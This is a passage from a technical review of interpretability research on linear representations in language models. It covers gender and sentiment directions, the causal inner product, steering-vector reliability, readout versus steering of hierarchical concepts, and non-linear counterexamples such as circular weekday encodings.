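None of these studies used the exclusion rule, so the best-known objection to the 2013 scores doesn't apply to them. The objections about the choice of relations and the number of possible answers still apply. Several also chose the best layer separately for each relation, which tends to raise their scores.

These results come from models well behind the frontier of late 2026, because the methods need access to a model's hidden states and often its weights, which the developers of the leading closed models don't release. Most of the models tested are small, and several are old, such as GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Apart from BLOOM, the largest is Qwen3.8 27B, which Rohweder and colleagues used.

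Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is only well defined for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, so these findings may not hold for others. The effect of model size is also unclear. OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B before its maps became reliable, which suggests that larger models may have linear maps for rarer facts. But Minegishi and colleagues trained small transformers and found that wider ones were sometimes worse at learning analogies.

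## Do transformers have gender and sentiment directions, and do they use them?

The last step of a transformer resembles word2vec's training task. The model takes the final hidden state for the text so far, *h*, and multiplies it by an output vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more likely to come next:

P(next token is y) is proportional to exp(*h* · *u*_y)

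Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a gender direction *g* among these output vectors. This direction would be shared by the offsets of pairs such as "king" and "queen", which ideally differ only in gender.

### From parallel offsets to reading and steering

If the offsets are parallel, linear readout follows in one line. The model's preference for "queen" over "king" is

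log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = *h* · (*u*_queen − *u*_king) = α (*h* · *g*)

where α is the length of this pair's offset. The first equality holds for any two words, even "king" and "carrot". The second says something about gender, because the same *g* has to work for king and queen, man and woman, and every other pair.

Steering adds a vector *s* to *h*. To favour feminine words, *s* must have a positive dot product with *g*. To leave other concepts unchanged, such as whether the text is in English or French, *s* must also be perpendicular to their directions. So *s* may have to differ from *g*, as the second column of this invented example shows.

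| | Coordinates A | Coordinates B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction among output vectors | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English–French direction among output vectors | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden state | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Vector that steers gender only | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In both columns, the hidden state has a dot product of 2 with the gender direction and 1 with the language direction, so the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Training depends only on the predictions, so it can't favour either version. But the gender and language directions are perpendicular in A and 45 degrees apart in B, so the cosine between two concept directions can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

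Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. Gender and the English–French difference qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. To find such coordinates, the researchers assume that learning that a random vocabulary word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. They then rescale the space so that the output vectors of the whole vocabulary spread equally in all directions. The resulting measure, which they call the causal inner product, replaces the ordinary dot product with

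⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov⁻¹ *v*

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. In the rescaled space, the directions for reading and steering coincide, so a list of word pairs is enough to build a steering vector. Other inner products would also meet the conditions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for preferring this one.

### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb endings, plurals, capitals, gender and translations between languages. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens. That rule excluded "princess", which Llama 2 splits into "prin" and "cess", and left 63 pairs for plurals but only 11 for gender.

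For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs to get a direction, then projected the pair's own offset onto it. In 26 of the 27 concepts, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats. This relation had also done badly in static word vectors.

Random word pairs are an easier baseline to beat than the shuffled pairs that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar used to rule out clustering in word vectors. The results for capitals, and for things and their colours, could therefore be partly due to clustering. This is less likely for inflections, which passed the shuffled test in static vectors.

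The researchers tested readout on Wikipedia passages in different languages. The French–Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated French passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. They did not run this test on passages about men and women, so the evidence that gender can be read from a passage this way is indirect.

They did test steering with gender. They collected 15 openings that Llama 2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing multiples of the gender vector to the final hidden state. The preference for "queen" over "king" rose, while the preference for "King" over "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next token. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" was the most likely next token at the strongest setting, and "queen" was second.

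After this addition, the only computation left is the multiplication by the output vectors. Adding a vector that has a positive dot product with queen − king must therefore raise "queen" relative to "king". The main open question was whether a direction averaged over 11 pairs would have a positive dot product and leave capitalisation unchanged, and it did both. But this result reveals little about how Llama 2 handles gender in its earlier layers. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear readout and the most effective steering in the middle layers. They list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

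### Would random vectors look the same?

Park and colleagues also measured the angles between the 27 directions. They found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this is trivially true in high dimensions. Llama 2's output vectors have 4,096 numbers each, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or 0.02. The rescaling adds to the problem because it evens out whatever structure the vectors had. In a longer online version, Golechha and colleagues apply the rescaling to the output vectors of an untrained model and find the same geometry.

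Much of their criticism concerns a follow-up paper. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They reported that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the "animal" direction, and that this fails when a random vector *r* takes the place of "animal". But the random case gives

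(mammal − *r*) · *r* = mammal · *r* − *r* · *r* ≈ −‖*r*‖²

since "mammal" and *r* are almost perpendicular. This can't be zero, so the comparison with random vectors tells us very little, as Lee and colleagues note.

The objection is convincing about the near-zero angles, but it doesn't explain the angles that were not close to zero, which were those between verb endings and between language pairs. It also doesn't explain why a left-out offset lines up with the average of the others, since random offsets would not do this.

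### Finding sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

There is evidence from inside the network for a sentiment direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 2.8 billion parameters. They built short reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", using either two positive or two negative words, and recorded the hidden states at the adjectives.

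The researchers computed a sentiment direction in five ways. The first two were taking the difference between the positive and negative averages and using the weights of a linear probe. Two more used no labels: the direction of greatest variation, and the line between two automatically found clusters. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction so that changing a hidden state along it changes the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction. The researchers had written the reviews to differ mainly in sentiment, which made the direction easier to find without labels.

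Unlike a static word vector, a transformer's hidden state can reflect negation. The researchers took 27 examples, such as "Don't doubt it", and compared the negated word's position in layer 1 and layer 10. Along the sentiment direction found by clustering, the word switched sides between the two layers in 96% of cases.

To see whether the models use the direction, they paired a positive text with a negative one and swapped only the hidden states' positions along *d*, a sentiment direction of length one:

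*h* → *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d* + (*h*′ · *d*) *d*

Here *h*′ is the hidden state from the other text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this reversed Pythia 1.4B's prediction, at the best layer for each method. The film reviews are phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that the model had classified correctly.

| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
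| DAS | 100 | 53.5 |
| Difference of averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Two clusters | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Greatest variation | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0 | 0.6 |

All five directions do far better than a random one, even though they came from only a few dozen adjectives. But the direction trained to change the output, found with DAS, reverses about three times as many predictions on real reviews as any other. A direction that separates positive from negative words can evidently miss much of what determines the model's predictions. Allowing DAS two or three dimensions didn't help, and on film reviews it lowered the share of reversals to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively.

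### Removing the direction, and the role of commas

Tigges and colleagues then deleted the DAS direction from Pythia 2.8B while it classified film reviews. They used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

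This test is stricter than Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment neuron, which removed the neuron only from a classifier's input. Here the model's later layers also had to work without the direction. The model still did somewhat better than chance, so some usable sentiment information lies outside that direction.

Next, they deleted the direction only at the commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half the full loss, even though commas have no sentiment themselves. Replacing the commas' entire hidden states with an average comma's lowered it by 19 points. So most of what the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

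Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, because the model stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it and reads it from there later. They also tested it with stories in which, for example, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. Swapping the information passed on from the phrases about parties, while leaving the information from their commas unchanged, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Swapping only the commas' information reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

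The sentiment direction the researchers found may be the main component of several more specific ones, and they don't claim it is universal. Whether sentiment has one axis from negative to positive or two separate directions is also a matter of description. If *x* is a direction for emotionally loaded words in general and *y* is the sentiment axis, then *x* + *y* represents positive words and *x* − *y* negative ones, so either pair can be computed from the other.

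These models are small and old, but related results exist for somewhat newer ones. Lee and colleagues list studies of steering from negative to positive sentiment in Llama 3 8B and of a linear representation of pessimism in Qwen 2.5 7B. In one 28-layer model, readout and steering for pessimism and several other traits worked best at layer 15.

### Why steering often fails

Steering usually works on average, but for many behaviours it has little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

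His steering vectors are average offsets, as in the experiments on word pairs. For each of 250 training questions, he ran the model once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer, then subtracted the second run's hidden state at layer 13 from the first run's. The steering vector is the average of the 250 differences. He then added it while the model answered 500 new questions and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the matching answer.

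Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual offsets had high cosine similarity with their average. It shifted the answers further, and the answers to fewer questions moved the wrong way. For the hardest behaviours, many offsets were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Parallel offsets therefore matter for steering as well as for word analogies, and checking for them before using the vector can show where steering is likely to work poorly.

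The second predictor was how well the vector separated the two kinds of hidden state. Braun projected them onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical standard deviation within each group

If the two groups average 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and the groups barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1, and they overlap heavily. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

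Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. This is plausible, but the offsets could also be scattered because a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with a good direction of its own. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations. Braun also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The resulting directions differed noticeably but steered about equally well, so there is no clear reason to treat any one of them as the direction for a behaviour.

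### Information that is readable but hard to steer

Information can also be easy to read from a model even when changing it has little effect on the model. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They fitted an affine map from each item to the category above it, much like the relation maps for capitals, and inverted the map to get a direction for each category.

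They measured how often these directions identified the right category from an item's hidden state. They also subtracted the right category's direction, added another category's direction, and checked whether the model now preferred the new category. The table shows both success rates in percent for two of the five subject areas.

| Model | Organisms, reading | Organisms, steering | Locations, reading | Locations, steering |
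|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 65 | 76 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 53 | 70 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81 | 35 | 77 | 55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 12 | 76 | 55 |

For organisms, categories are about as easy to read from Qwen3 14B as from Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen3 14B is far harder to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted to one subject area often still identified categories in another, but steering edits succeeded much less often across areas, and for some combinations almost never.

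Shuffling the category labels lowered accuracy to below 2% in every model, so the reading scores reflect real pairs, not just the difference between items and categories. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because Qwen3 14B may not use this information, or may use it through a direction that the map didn't find. Sentiment is a similar case, where DAS found a more effective direction than the linear probe did.

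### All features or only some?

The general idea behind these experiments, the linear representation hypothesis, became popular through *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues. Lee and colleagues searched for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 from 2022, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025.

The 2022 paper also addressed how a network could hold more features than it has dimensions. It describes a hidden state as a sum,

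*h* = *b* + x₁*W*₁ + x₂*W*₂ + x₃*W*₃ + …

where each *W* is a feature's direction, each x is its strength in the current text, and *b* is a constant. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product with *W*₁ gives roughly x₁ plus small errors from the other features. With cosines of about 0.016 and ten other features of strength 1, the typical error is only 0.05. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof uses random, nearly perpendicular vectors. The property that makes Park and colleagues' angles uninformative is thus also what gives the hypothesis room for so many concepts.

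In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version says that some are.

One clear counterexample would be enough to refute the strong version, and researchers have proposed several. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, as the months do in static word vectors. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Rotating the axis can separate them, but along any straight line the positions rise for part of the week and fall for the rest, so the model needs both coordinates to work out "one day later".

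Whether this refutes the strong version depends on what counts as linear. A linear probe with one score per day identifies all seven days perfectly, because each day's vector has its highest dot product with itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore treats weekdays as a two-dimensional feature compatible with linearity, while Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample.

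A recurrent network is a clearer case. Lee and colleagues describe research in which such a network stored a token's position in concentric layers. If position depends on distance from the centre, no weighted sum of the coordinates can recover it, because points in opposite directions can be equally far out. This network wasn't a transformer, but the strong version covers all neural networks.

The sentiment results are enough to support the weak version, which claims only that some features are represented linearly. But no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them.

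### What a testable claim has to specify

For this reason, Lee and colleagues tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

A small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. Either label can be worked out from the other if one knows whose turn it is, but the conversion isn't linear, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next.

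"Gender" is similarly ambiguous. Park and colleagues used it to mean the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while other researchers used it to mean the stereotypes a model applies after a sentence such as "I asked the nurse a question". A direction that represents one may not represent the other.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that papers often conflate. The first is that the information is present in linear form, which by their definition requires a matrix W and a constant *b* for which W*h* + *b* predicts the feature with an average error below a stated limit. The second is that the model uses the information, which requires that a specified change to *h* produce the matching change in the output.

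Tigges and colleagues showed that Pythia 2.8B uses a sentiment direction when it classifies single sentences from film reviews. Park and colleagues showed that a gender vector steers Llama 2's choice between "king" and "queen" at the last layer. Claims this narrow are easy to test, but, as Lee and colleagues recognise, each new model and each new feature needs its own experiment, and no theory yet predicts which features will be linear in which models.

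### A family of claims

Yao and colleagues argue that even a claim with all these details can be ambiguous, because "direction" refers to different mathematical objects. An offset is added to a hidden state, whereas a probe's weights turn a hidden state into a number. Both have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them by cosine or add a probe's weights to a hidden state as if they were an offset.

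In the invented gender example, the vectors for reading and steering gender are both (1, 0) in coordinates A. In coordinates B, which describe the same model, the reading vector is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (1, −1), so adding the reading vector would also push the model towards French. To treat the two as one direction, a researcher has to choose a way of measuring angles, as Park and colleagues did explicitly with the causal inner product.

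In some parts of a transformer, angles between vectors don't reflect what the model computes. An attention head uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to set how much one token draws on another. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing that of every key by 10 leaves all these dot products unchanged. But the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. This rescaling doesn't affect the hidden states between layers, where Tigges and colleagues measured sentiment.

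Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's weights are facts about that model. But they say that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from them should first show that the angles stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start.
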